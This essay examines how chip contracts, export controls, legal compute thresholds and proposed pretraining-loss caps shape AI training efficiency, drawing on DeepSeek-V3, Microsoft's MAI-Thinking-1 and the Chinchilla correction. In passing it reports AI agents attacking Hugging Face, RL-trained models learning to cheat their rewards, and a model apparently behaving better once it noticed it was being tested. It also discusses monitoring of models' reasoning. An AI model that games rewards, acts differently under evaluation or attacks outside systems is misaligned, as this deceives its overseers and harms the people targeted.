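Long contracts can put a tenant in this situation. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* quotes Anthropic's draft prospectus on its minimum payments: "If our actual spend falls short, we must pay Google the difference." Anthropic has similar terms with Amazon. At the time of that draft, about 80% of Anthropic's planned spending was non-cancelable or due regardless of how much it used.

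A fixed contract can affect the size of a training run. If a company must pay for 100,000 chips and needs 70,000 of them for customers and experiments, a 90-day training run adds nothing to its bill whether it uses 15,000 chips or all of the remaining 30,000. A run on 40,000 would require 10,000 more chips at short notice. Short-term capacity usually costs more, as Tom's Hardware notes. At $4 per chip per hour, the extra chips would cost $86 million. Because the company would save nothing by using fewer than 30,000 chips and would have to pay heavily to use more, its training run will probably use about 30,000, whatever its researchers think about scaling.

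A developer with idle chips has no reason to save them, but it still wants the best model it can get. A method that doubles training efficiency helps a run on free chips as much as one on expensive chips. The developer will almost certainly use that gain to train a better model, whereas if chips were scarce it might train an equally good model for less money.

Idle chips were rare in 2026. Rents for chips were rising, and Hargreaves Lansdown's *SpaceX (Q3 Results)* forecast further increases. More chips could sit idle when the capacity on order arrives. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest deals would cost an average of about $103 billion a year once delivered, more than twice its annualized second-quarter revenue. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports Anthropic's warning that its revenue depends mostly on usage while many of its infrastructure costs are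 fixed. Observer's *Dario Amodei’s Anthropic IPO Faces a Test Beyond the A.I. Market* (2026) describes the opposite risk, that data centres arrive late and Anthropic can't serve its existing customers.

The SpaceX contract is the main exception. Its fixed periods end in January and March 2027. After that, Anthropic can return the chips on 90 days' notice, so it can save money by using fewer of them. The chips cost about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, which is due in December 2026, just before the large training run that Anthropic has postponed to January.

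SpaceX had the same problem as an owner of computing power. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) explains that xAI had become such a minor player that it couldn't make use of Colossus 1. While the data centre had no other user, a wasteful Grok run there would have cost SpaceX little beyond electricity. Then Anthropic rented it. According to SpaceX's prospectus, quoted in Willison (2026), Grok 5 was training at the second site, Colossus 2, where Anthropic was also renting capacity. A chip that SpaceX uses for Grok there may be one it could rent out. In this case, selling computing power made wasteful training more expensive, which is the opposite of the suspected effect.

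### Do investors prefer chips to ideas?

Investors might push a developer towards scale even if research made more financial sense for the developer. In *Why frontier labs are scaling-pilled* (Inverted Passion), the entrepreneur Paras Chopra suggests that investors back scaling because its results are predictable, whereas waiting for a brilliant researcher to discover a better algorithm is a gamble. Factories can make chips much faster than companies can find such researchers, and chips can search for patterns without a break.

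How much this matters should depend on the type of investor. A lender gets the same repayment whether the borrower does well or spectacularly, so a 10% chance of a breakthrough adds little for the lender. Chips also reassure a lender because another company can rent them if the borrower fails. A shareholder would share in the gains from a breakthrough, so may be happy to gamble. A developer that borrows to expand should therefore feel more pressure towards predictable spending than one that sells shares.

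Most of Chopra's essay is about why more computing power lets a model solve more problems, but Chopra also argues that a developer can use that power to make training more efficient. Loss per FLOP is easy to measure, so a company can set many AI agents to work on reducing the FLOP needed and keep the changes that succeed. Chopra thinks the frontier developers are already doing this. If so, investors who pay for chips are also paying for better methods. Chopra's main doubt is that some valuable problems may have solutions that are hard to check, and more computing power helps much less with those.

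Investors don't seem to have forced Anthropic to choose between research and computing power. By the end of June 2026 it had raised $141.1 billion and still held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. It could have afforded much more of both, had the chips been available. In its prospectus, Anthropic does tell investors that computing power will be the main limit on the industry, a claim that conveniently justifies its contracts. But its core business plan, as thezvi reads it, is to use AI to improve AI. That is a fairly risky bet on research, since thezvi reports that Anthropic expects to lose to rivals if it fails at this.

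Meta's shares rose 8.8% in a day on the news that it might sell spare computing capacity. If shareholders keep rewarding rental income, Meta's AI researchers will have to show that a training run is worth more than renting out the chips. The Decoder's *Meta follows SpaceX's playbook and builds a cloud business* is harsher, concluding that if Meta has capacity to spare, building better models of its own apparently doesn't appeal to it enough.

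OpenAI has given investors a simpler reason to pay for chips, which is that its revenue has tracked its computing capacity. The capacity of the data centres it rents rose from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. More chips may have let OpenAI serve more customers, or more customers may have paid for more chips. OpenAI prefers the first explanation. But if a shortage of chips was limiting revenue, halving the computing needed per answer would have raised revenue about as much as doubling the chips used for serving, so the correlation supports efficiency as much as expansion.

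It also isn't a general rule. Anthropic's revenue rose 14-fold between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, while its spending on computing and infrastructure rose less than fourfold.

### Customers who buy cheaper models

Pressure from customers to lower prices gives a developer a more direct reason to care about efficiency. Big Technology reports that Ramp, a business spending company, found that frontier models' share of its customers' AI spending fell from 53% at the start of August 2026 to 45% at the start of September. Ramp's chief economist, Ara Kharazian, said that OpenAI and Anthropic's competition was coming from other American models. The drop covers only one month, and the share has moved up and down before.

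OpenAI charged $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens for GPT-6 Astra, while Meta charged $1.25 and $4.25 for Muse Spark. A job with a million tokens of input and 200,000 of output would cost $20 with Astra and $2.10 with Muse Spark. A company that finds both models good enough for a task such as sorting invoices has little reason to pay for Astra.

But this pressure is mainly to lower the cost of answers, and a developer can respond by training a smaller model with extra compute. A customer who switches to a cheap model may therefore be switching to one that was trained less efficiently.

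A company with an enormous number of chips can still need to economize on them to make a product profitable. According to KSAT's *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* (2026), Zuckerberg told analysts in October that Muse, the personal agent Meta launched that summer, needs a lot of computing power, and that Meta expects to make it more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year. This target concerns the cost of running the agent, so it isn't evidence about training.

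### What the sellers train and publish

If selling computing power turned a company against efficient methods, its research should reflect that. Microsoft sells computing power, and Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1*, a detailed technical report published in June 2026, describes a reasoning model that the company trained from scratch. The model has 34.7 billion active parameters and trained on 33.55 trillion tokens before reinforcement learning. At the usual estimate of 6 FLOP per active parameter per token, that training took about 7 × 10^24 FLOP. On H100s running at 40% of their top 16-bit speed, it would take about 4.9 million chip-hours and cost about $12 million at $2.50 per chip-hour.

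Microsoft tests almost every change to its pretraining by measuring the "efficiency gain", which is how much more computing power the current design would need to reach the same loss as the new one. A gain of 1.3 means the current design would need 30% more. To calculate the gain, researchers train a series of models of increasing size with the current design and fit a scaling law to the results. They then train a model with the new design and use the scaling law to estimate how much computing power the current design would need to match it. They repeat this at several sizes because, according to Microsoft, the benefits of new methods and datasets often shrink as runs get larger.

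Microsoft usually measures the computing needed for training in FLOP, but it uses training time when the hardware matters. In one test, on models with up to 2.6 billion active parameters, it compared its mixture-of-experts design with a more common alternative. The alternative needed about 3% less arithmetic but about 22% more time on the same chips (gains of 1.03 in FLOP and 0.82 in time). Microsoft kept its own design. Cloud customers pay for time on a chip, so one would expect this choice from a company that takes seriously the rent it loses by using chips itself. On a run with $54 million of lost rent, the alternative would have raised that loss to about $66 million.

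Other choices made Microsoft's training somewhat less efficient. It trained its model on about 970 tokens per active parameter, whereas the most efficient range is roughly 100 to 200, according to the report. With the same 7 × 10^24 FLOP and 150 tokens per parameter, Microsoft could have trained a model with about 88 billion active parameters on 13 trillion tokens. That model would probably have had a lower loss, but each answer would have taken 2.5 times as much computing. Microsoft says it wanted a compact model for heavy use.

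Microsoft also avoided two common shortcuts, pretraining on text written by language models and distilling from other companies' models, although it concedes that distillation is a faster way to acquire abilities. It wants data suitable for business customers and believes that imitation makes a model harder to steer and improve later. These reasons would apply equally to a company that rented all its chips, so the choices are weak evidence that selling computing power leads a developer to train wastefully.

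The model also depends heavily on methods that other sellers of computing power published. Its basic design, the Transformer, came from Google researchers. Its attention pattern, which comes from Google's Gemma 3, has five layers that attend only to nearby tokens for every one that can attend to the whole text. This greatly reduces the computing that attention needs in training and the memory the model needs when it answers. Google researchers also published the correction to the split between parameters and text, in a paper that probably saved other developers more computing than any other of the past five years. Even Nvidia, which has the most obvious interest in selling chips, published the technique Microsoft uses to compress data before sending it to the model's experts.

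Google published several of these methods before chatbots became a large business, but it has been much less open about its recent Gemini models. OpenAI and Anthropic also keep their training methods secret, though neither makes its money by renting out computing power. Rivalry between developers explains the secrecy at all three companies, while a wish to keep customers renting chips could explain it only at Google.

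Amazon, which also rents out computing power on a large scale, released its Ergo model in December 2026. Judging how efficiently Amazon trained Ergo would require knowing the size of the training run as well as the model's test scores. A low price per task would not be enough evidence, because it could come from a small model, a subsidy or Amazon's own chips.

### Are owners less efficient than tenants?

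A ranking of the big developers supports the suspicion, but only weakly. In May 2026, Second Thoughts counted five companies that had been able to spend enough to develop a leading model and judged that only OpenAI and Anthropic were getting success for their money. Those two mostly rent their chips, while Google, Meta and xAI, which lagged behind, mostly own theirs. Even if ownership had no effect, the two renters would take the top two places by chance one time in ten, and a sample of five companies could hardly show a stronger pattern.

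xAI probably rented out chips because few people used its models, which left it with chips to spare. Second Thoughts blames Meta's troubles on dysfunction and changes of leadership, and suggests that Google's many established products hindered it. Any of these problems could lead a company with many chips to produce a disappointing model, even if it had no financial interest in waste.

The companies don't divide neatly into owners and renters. Google rents from SpaceX, Meta rents from Google, and Anthropic is moving towards dedicated data centres and chips that it leases directly. Researchers also can't use all of their parent company's chips. Epoch AI guesses that Google DeepMind, which develops Gemini, uses slightly under half of Google's computing power. Epoch isn't sure that DeepMind had more at the end of 2025 than OpenAI, which had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s. Google's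 researchers may therefore have been as short of chips as their rivals.

The ranking also measures success rather than efficiency. Microsoft, which rents out computing power, describes MAI-Thinking-1 as competitive with Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 across many benchmarks. If Sonnet 4.6 took more than 7 × 10^24 FLOP to train, Microsoft may well have trained its model more efficiently, but Anthropic hasn't published a figure for Sonnet 4.6.

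Comparing one company before and after it started renting out chips would remove some of these differences. SpaceX is the obvious candidate, because its deal with Anthropic began in May 2026 and quickly gave its spare chips a high price. If Grok's training compute fell afterwards while its scores kept improving, that would be decent evidence that developers economize on compute when using their own chips means losing rental income. The evidence would still come from only one company, which was losing important staff at the time.

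## What do developers do when they cannot use more chips?

Most developers that ran short of chips in 2026 could get more by paying higher rent or waiting for a new data centre. Chinese developers face a harder limit because the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Nvidia responded with the H800, a version of its H100 that does AI arithmetic at about the same speed but exchanges data with neighbouring chips less than half as fast. In October 2023 the US banned sales of the H800 to China too. If a shortage of chips leads developers to train more efficiently, the effect should be visible at these Chinese companies.

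The usual example is DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024. Its full training took 2.788 million chip-hours on 2,048 H800s, according to DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 11 times as many chip-hours (30.84 million) on better chips, H100s, and did no better on most tests (Josephson, 2025, *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*).

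### Where the saving came from

Llama uses all of its 405 billion parameters for every token. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, because it is a mixture of experts. Most of its parameters are in small sub-networks called experts. For each token, a router picks eight experts to use alongside one that is always active. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a paper by DeepSeek engineers, reports that training takes about 250 billion operations per token, compared with 2,448 billion for Llama.

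In this design, the router tends to send too many tokens to a few experts, leaving the chips that hold the others idle. Developers usually add a penalty for imbalance to the training objective, but a strong penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead gave each expert a small positive or negative adjustment that affects only the router's choice. After every training step, the software lowers the adjustment for overloaded experts and raises it for underused ones.

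DeepSeek also did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which are faster to multiply than 16-bit numbers and take half the memory. A mixture of experts sends a lot of data between chips, which the H800 does slowly. So DeepSeek's engineers had each chip compute on one batch of text while sending and receiving data for another.

The fourth method, compressed attention, mainly saves memory when the model is answering. A Transformer stores some numbers for every token it has already processed, so that it doesn't have to calculate them again. DeepSeek-V3 compresses these to about 70 kilobytes per token, compared with 516 for Llama. A conversation of 100,000 tokens therefore takes up 7 gigabytes of a chip's 80, instead of 52. This makes the model much cheaper to serve and also saves time in RL.

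The mixture of experts accounts for nearly all of the elevenfold saving. DeepSeek trained on 14.8 trillion tokens and Meta on about 15.6 trillion. Multiplying by the operations per token gives 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-V3 and 3.8 × 10^25 for Llama, a ratio of slightly more than 10. The rest of the saving came from DeepSeek's chips, which each did about 12% more operations per hour than Meta's. That gain is small given that 8-bit arithmetic can run at twice the speed, so the 8-bit numbers and the careful scheduling probably mostly made up for the H800's slow connections.

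### What the comparison leaves out

At $2 per chip-hour, DeepSeek's final training run cost $5.576 million, a number that alarmed investors in American AI companies. DeepSeek stated in its report that this figure excludes earlier research and trial runs. If the final run took about a tenth of DeepSeek's research computing, as at OpenAI and Z.ai, the total cost would be around $50 million.

The figure also leaves out the training of a second model. DeepSeek trained V3 to reason partly by distillation from its R1 series, and the 5,000 chip-hours it lists for all the work after pretraining are far too few to include training R1.

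The comparison with Llama also makes DeepSeek-V3 look more efficient because Meta built Llama as a very large dense model, meaning one that uses every parameter for every token. The factor of 11 therefore reflects Meta's decisions as much as DeepSeek's. Alibaba's Qwen 72B is also dense but much smaller, and needs 394 billion operations per token, so DeepSeek-V3's saving per token against Qwen is only 37%. DeepSeek-V3's real advantage over Qwen is larger than that because it is the better model.

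### Did the shortage cause the methods?

Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued in a January 2025 essay that DeepSeek-V3 was roughly what people should have expected. He judged V3 somewhat worse than American models developed about a year earlier. By his reckoning, costs fall fourfold a year and the difference in quality accounts for another factor of two, so a cost about eight times lower would be on trend. In a passage that Josephson quotes, Amodei wrote that every frontier company regularly finds improvements of about 1.2-fold, sometimes twofold, and occasionally tenfold. In his account, American companies had spent the savings on building better models instead of releasing cheaper ones.

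Amodei runs a competitor of DeepSeek and was defending export controls in the same essay, so the claim needs checking against other numbers. OpenAI's GPT-4 probably took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train and came out 21 months before V3. At the older estimate of threefold progress a year, a developer in late 2024 should have been able to match it with about a seventh of the computing. DeepSeek used between a fifth and a sixth and got a better model than the original GPT-4, which is a good result but not far from the trend.

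The opposing view is that DeepSeek found these methods because it had to. Zhao and colleagues describe fitting each design decision to the limits of their hardware. Necessity surely explains how they scheduled communication, since a company with H100s has less of a problem to solve there. Epoch AI adds that a company with small training runs may be more willing to try an unproven method, because a failed run wastes less money. However, the failed run wastes just as large a share of a small budget.

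The mixture of experts produced most of the saving, but the argument that scarcity led to its use is weak. Google, which has more chips than anyone, was publishing work on very large mixtures of experts years earlier. Alibaba was under the same export controls as DeepSeek and still released a dense 72-billion-parameter model. So a shortage is neither necessary nor sufficient for a developer to adopt the method. Treating DeepSeek as the test case also introduces some selection bias, because many Chinese companies were short of chips and most attention goes to the one that did best.

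The controls seem to explain why developers used methods that got around slow connections. Those methods mostly recovered what the controls had taken away. The controls explain much less of the reduction in FLOP.

### A method that both sides can use

Suppose a leading developer trains with 10^26 FLOP and a follower with 10^25. If both adopt a method that doubles training efficiency, the leader still has ten times as much effective compute. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (Epoch AI, April 2026) argues on this basis that a more efficient method narrows the gap only if it helps the follower more than the leader.

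Some of the best methods improve efficiency more at larger scales, which widens the gap between companies. If a method triples efficiency at 10^25 FLOP and improves it sixfold at 10^26, the gap in effective compute between companies training at those two scales grows from 10-fold to 20-fold once both use it. Josephson thinks DeepSeek's most valuable methods worked this way. DeepSeek published them along with the model, so richer companies could copy them immediately.

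Developers with fewer chips can also quickly copy those with more. After OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, several developers produced their own within months. Epoch AI estimates that training DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and guesses, very roughly, that o1 took ten times that.

Distillation is the main method that helps followers much more than leaders. DeepSeek used it to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on answers from R1. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, the 32-billion-parameter student scored 62.1% and the 1.5-billion-parameter student scored 33.8%, compared with 71.5% for R1. The students did better on MATH, a set of competition problems, where even the smallest scored 83.9% against R1's 97.3%, so the math scores alone would overstate how much ability distillation transfers. Epoch AI guesses that, over a broad range of abilities, distillation reduces the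 computing a follower needs by several times, but less than tenfold.

### How far behind are the companies with fewer chips?

Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average. ChinaTalk's December 2026 article *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites this estimate but would add two months, because American companies often use their best models internally before releasing them.

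The same article describes how the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, tried to explain the gap. The leading American developers have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, counting chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Based on how ability has risen with computing power in the past, that difference alone should give the Americans a lead of about 13 months. The institute estimates that Chinese developers make up about half of that lead through distillation, leaving six or seven months, which is close to the measured gap.

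The agreement suggests that Chinese companies have gained little from better methods of their own. ChinaTalk doubts they have such an advantage, because companies with more chips can run more experiments. But a 16-fold difference is four doublings, so on the institute's figures each doubling corresponds to only about three months. The two months that ChinaTalk adds for unreleased models could therefore hide a sizeable difference in efficiency, or make one appear where there is none. These estimates are precise enough to rule out a tenfold Chinese advantage in methods, but not a small advantage or disadvantage.

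There may soon be a better test of how much distillation helps. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its new defences have cut the data that distillers collect from Claude by 90 to 99%. If distillation is worth half a year and the defences hold, Chinese models should fall further behind in 2027. The defences may not hold, since resellers in China offer access to Claude through foreign accounts. Even when Claude's reasoning is hidden, a customer who asks it to fix a program can see which files it edits and which tests it runs, and can train another model to do the same.

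Many of these companies also publish their models' weights, the trained parameters, so the gap between open and closed models has followed a similar course. Epoch AI finds that open models lag closed ones by a fairly steady amount. But the gap also depends on which developers choose to publish. Baidu began releasing open models after DeepSeek-R1, while Alibaba has been moving away from open releases and Meta has wavered. If a strong developer stops publishing, the gap widens even if no developer has become worse at training.

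### The threshold at 10^26

Governments can also limit computing power by law, or at least make large training runs less attractive. Two American state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, apply to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, according to 凤凰网. Neither law forbids larger runs, but developers who exceed the threshold take on duties such as reporting serious safety incidents, which California currently requires within 15 days.

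These duties probably have little effect on how a company with billions of dollars in quarterly revenue trains its models, because they are cheap compared with a better model. The larger problem is that the law doesn't cover capable models that were trained efficiently. In the summer of 2026, AI agents made by OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. SB 53 didn't cover the incident, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Anthropic's Sam McCandlish blames the law's reliance on the 10^26 threshold, IT之家 reports.

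When Anthropic supported SB 53, it called the law's threshold of 10^26 operations a starting point. Since June 2026 it has asked for 10^25 instead, which would cover more of its own models. The lower threshold would still not cover DeepSeek-V3, which took about 4 × 10^24, and probably not Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1. It would also become outdated as training gets more efficient. If the computing needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, then in about two years 10^25 operations would produce a model as capable as 10^26 produces today. At the 16-fold yearly rate that Scher found for developers catching up, this would take ten months.

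### Limiting the loss instead

A threshold in FLOP measures how much computing a developer uses, but not how efficient its training methods are. Pretraining loss reflects both. In a November 2026 essay published by OpenAI, Jakub Pachocki proposed that frontier developers agree on a limit based on loss and other measurements, and promise not to exceed it until they can better understand and monitor their models. The agreement would name a concrete milestone, such as a successor to today's practice of checking a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, and developers would set the next limit once they reached it.

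PYMNTS notes that Pachocki set no first limit and no date. He expects new and unpredictable abilities once the loss on OpenAI's test set falls to between 0.68 and 0.70. OpenAI's unreleased November model had a loss of 0.732, which was 0.029 lower than GPT-6.2 Astra's. Another drop of that size would bring the loss to 0.703, just above that range.

Under such a limit, a developer could not get a stronger base model from more chips or better pretraining methods, so it would have to improve the model in some other way, most obviously with RL. This was the main point of the reply Kaplan published for Anthropic in December. The loss hardly reflects gains from RL, so a limit could stop a developer from training GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3. Kaplan expects developers would take smaller, cheaper base models and apply very heavy RL to them. They might even move some ordinary next-token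 prediction into the RL stage, where nobody would measure it.

OpenAI's history supports Kaplan here. Its models improved a great deal during the years when their loss was nearly flat, while OpenAI was training much as a company under a loss limit would. thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* attributes almost all of that progress to reasoning and other work after pretraining.

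Kaplan's second objection is that a developer could easily make the loss look worse. Developers normally shrink the adjustments to the model near the end of pretraining, which lowers the loss quickly. A company could measure the loss before doing this. It could also add a second training objective, or format the test text in a way the model hasn't seen. The finished model would be about as good as before, and customers don't pay for low loss. By contrast, a company that wanted a low score on a capability index would have to sell a worse product or lie.

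Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give an extreme example in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. A model that never produces the letter Z could be extremely capable, yet its measured loss would be infinite because it would assign zero probability to any text containing a Z. An auditor would catch that, and could catch subtler tricks by training the model a little further to see whether the loss drops suddenly. It would be harder to judge a company that changed its training objective for what might be good reasons. All three still favour the proposal because they think that an imperfect limit would slow development and that companies could amend it.

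Kaplan also argues that the shift to RL would be dangerous. Anthropic runs thousands of RL environments, the practice settings in which models attempt tasks, and a badly designed reward in one of them can teach a model to cheat to raise its score. Automated tests of four Claude models with similar later training found less misbehaviour in those with stronger pretraining, with the misbehaviour score falling from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan concedes that this result is preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 was also the best at noticing that it was being tested and may have behaved better as a result.

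Anthropic would rather combine loss with capability scores, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up research. It also wants outside evaluators to work inside the companies, and wants the companies to pause before using a new model to help build the next one.

### Would a cap redirect research or slow it down?

How developers respond depends partly on the kind of limit they face. Export controls reduce a country's total supply of chips, including those for experiments, while a cap on the size of a single training run still lets a company use the rest of its chips for research.

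In the budget model from earlier, with a research exponent of 0.5, a company puts two thirds of its computing into the final run. Suppose a rule limits that run to a tenth of the budget. If the company moves everything else into experiments, its effective compute falls to about a quarter of what it would have been without the rule. If it leaves its research computing unchanged, its effective compute falls to 15%. Moving computing into experiments therefore helps, but in the short run the company recovers far less than it loses.

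How much developers can improve efficiency over several years without more chips depends on whether the gains come mostly from larger training runs, or whether researchers would turn to methods that work at a fixed size. Forethought applies this question to proposals such as an international limit of 10^24 FLOP, whose supporters also want to restrict research because they expect methods to improve threefold a year. If most of those gains depend on growing runs, the limit would work better than its supporters think, and the restrictions on research would matter less.

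The table assumes that without a cap, effective compute at the frontier grows 12-fold a year, as Ord estimated, and that a cap stops training runs from growing at all.

| Case | Growth in effective compute per year | Time to grow 100-fold |
|---|---|---|
| No cap | 12-fold | 1.9 years |
| Cap, and scale creates most efficiency | At most 1.9-fold | At least 7 years |
| Cap, and methods improve threefold a year as before | 3-fold | 4.2 years |
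| Cap, and redirected researchers double that pace | 9-fold | 2.1 years |

The second row uses the gain that the MIT team's results imply at a fixed 10^18 FLOP. This gain is an upper limit because it includes the one-off switch to Transformers. For a cap not to slow progress, research would have to advance about 2.3 times as fast as the old threefold rate.

METR's finding that Anthropic doubled its pace without faster growth in training compute makes it plausible that developers can make up for limited chips with more efficient training, which would have seemed far-fetched a few years ago. If other developers can do what Anthropic did, the view that most efficiency gains come from scale fits the years up to 2023 better than 2026. A cap on the compute used in a single training run would then mostly change how developers train, and would slow them down much less than it once would have.

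Anthropic began a small version of this experiment in November, when it postponed the pretraining of its next flagship model by at least six weeks. Smaller-scale research continues and will offset some of the delay, but by no means all of it, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). At the threefold rate, six weeks of research makes training about 14% more efficient, while the frontier as a whole would gain about 33% in that time. Anthropic has also moved dozens of engineers from capabilities to safety and security, which should reduce the offset, though its training efficiency has probably been improving faster than threefold a year.

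After a pause ends, a company still has the methods it found during the pause. Larsen and colleagues worry that developers under a limit would accumulate unused improvements. If the limit then lapsed, or somebody broke it, progress could jump nearly back to its old path. Thieves or departing employees could also take the methods to a company that never accepted the limit. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, identifies the same concern in Anthropic's reply to OpenAI, that developers would use the wait to find better ways to train.

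A government that wanted to slow the methods as well would have to limit the computing used for research. California is considering this. Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations in the autumn of 2026, but they are not yet law. They would let the state cap how much computing a company uses to have AI do AI research, according to Wiblin's *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*. Companies would also have to disclose how much they use for it, CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports.

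The budget model suggests that a rule limiting automated research would push a company back towards larger training runs. With both research exponents at 0.5, the company would spend a quarter of its computing on AI agents, a quarter on experiments and half on the final run. If the state capped agents at 5%, effective compute would fall by about 36%, but the final run's share of computing would rise to 63%.

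## How do know-how and culture limit what a developer tries?

A developer with plenty of chips and no legal cap can still waste them if its researchers believe something false, as most of the industry did between 2020 and 2022. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, by Jared Kaplan and colleagues, advised developers to put most of their extra computing into larger models and only a little into more text. By this rule, a developer with ten times the computing should make its model about 5.5 times larger and train it on 1.8 times as many tokens.

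Companies followed the advice. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, and Microsoft and Nvidia's MT-NLG had 530 billion, but all three were trained on roughly 300 billion tokens.

In March 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind concluded in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* that a model's parameters and training text should grow at the same rate. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, using about as much computing as Gopher. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tests, including by more than 7 points on MMLU, an exam that covers dozens of academic and professional subjects. It also needed about a quarter as much computing per answer.

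The two rules diverge as computing budgets grow. With a thousand times the computing power, the 2020 rule calls for a model about 166 times larger and about 6 times as much training text, while the 2022 rule multiplies both by about 32. Commercial strategy can't explain why developers followed the 2020 rule, because it produced models that were worse and more expensive to serve.

### Why the first rule was wrong

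Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning rate, which controls how much each training step adjusts the parameters. Developers usually lower it over a run. Kaplan's team used one long schedule for every run, so any run they judged early had not yet benefited from the lower rate. This made short training look worse than it was.

That explanation was also mostly wrong. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, reproduced the 2020 result and then corrected one thing at a time. The table shows the exponent a in the rule that the best model size grows as C^a, where C is training compute. When a is 0.5, parameters and text grow equally fast.

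| Set-up (each row keeps the corrections above it, except as noted) | Exponent |
|---|---|
| Reproduction of the 2020 method | 0.84 |
| Count the computing in the model's last layer | 0.71 |
| Shorten the warm-up for small models | 0.60 |
| Fit the fall in the learning rate to each run's length | 0.57 |
| Tune the training settings for each model size, with no fall in the learning rate | 0.50 |

(Kaplan and colleagues' own raw fit was 0.88, which they adjusted to 0.73.)

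The last layer turns the model's internal numbers into a prediction. Leaving it out understated the computing by about 10% for the larger models but by roughly 90% for the smallest. The warm-up is the period at the start of training when the learning rate rises from zero. Kaplan's lasted about 1.6 billion tokens for every model, which was longer than the smallest ones should ideally have trained in total. Getting through it took extra text, so small models seemed to need more text than they really did. The trend from small to large models then wrongly suggested that large ones needed very little.

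These ordinary mistakes in small runs became expensive because developers extended the curve from models of at most 1.5 billion parameters to models a hundred times that size.

### Why nobody noticed for two years

A developer could usually afford to train its largest model only once, as Hoffmann and colleagues point out, so it never saw how a smaller model would have performed with the same budget. Comparing different companies' models didn't help much either, because they were all trained on similar amounts of text. The rule also seemed to work, since each larger model was better than the last.

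Cost is a weaker excuse for missing the error. Porian's team found the causes with about 900 training runs on models with under a billion parameters. The largest compute budget they compared was about 2.6 × 10^19 FLOP. Even if every run had used that much, the total would have been about 7% of the compute used to train GPT-3. The team had the advantage of knowing there was an error to find, but a company planning a series of giant models could easily have justified that much checking.

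The 2020 paper also contained clues. One chart shows that the best training length for many budgets was close to the warm-up or shorter, which should have looked odd. The paper also noted that researchers typically trained smaller models for longer than its rule advised, and attributed this to hardware constraints. Their choices may well have been closer to the best split than the rule was.

Researchers still disagree even about the correction. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, disputes the confidence intervals that Hoffmann's team reported. *Agentic Large Language Models* still gives a version of the explanation that Porian's team rejected. A company could probably misunderstand its own private results for as long as researchers have misunderstood this famous public one.

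### What papers don't teach

Some of what a developer needs to know, such as how to mix training data, rarely appears in papers. Jeff Dean, then Google's chief scientist, told the podcast Latent Space that his team would love to train Gemini on data from 200 more languages, but that this would displace something else. The model might get worse at Perl, an older programming language, or at reasoning about images. To choose well, a team has to know roughly how much of one ability it loses for each gain in another. It learns this mainly by training models on different mixtures.

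Keeping a large run going is another such skill. In a 2025 podcast, members of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 team described a crash so rare, perhaps once in every hundred or thousand steps, that they could easily have dismissed it. According to Deciphr AI's notes on the podcast, *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, the team voted on what was causing several apparently unrelated problems, and the true cause got the fewest votes. It was a bug in how PyTorch, a widely used open-source training package, added up numbers. Most PyTorch users never ran the faulty code. Fixing it made all the problems disappear.

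The team also had to judge which worrying signals were real. One member estimated that things looked really bad and then turned out to be fine "probably about half the time", according to *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes on Glenn Lockwood's website. At $2 per chip-hour, stopping a run on 65,000 chips for a day costs about $3 million, but ignoring a real fault could ruin months of work. A team learns to tell real faults from false alarms mostly by watching earlier runs.

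Small experiments need similar judgement, both because methods scale differently and because, as the GPT-4.5 team found, a method can look good simply because it helps the model memorize text that resembles the test set. This is one reason OpenAI tests on its private code. A researcher at another company who hears only that a method "worked" at OpenAI doesn't learn at what size, on which test, or after how many failures.

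### Five to ten people

On the same podcast, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked how small a team could now retrain GPT-4 from scratch. Alex Paino of the GPT-4.5 team guessed five to ten people. According to Deciphr AI's notes, GPT-4.5 took hundreds of people and almost all of OpenAI's effort.

The small team would use software, data and monitoring tools that hundreds of colleagues had built. OpenAI's code now contains solutions to much of what was difficult about GPT-4, so a new employee can use them without rediscovering them. If the same ten people left to start a company, they would know which ideas worked but would have to rebuild the tools. They would also find their former employer's newest methods much harder to reproduce than GPT-4.

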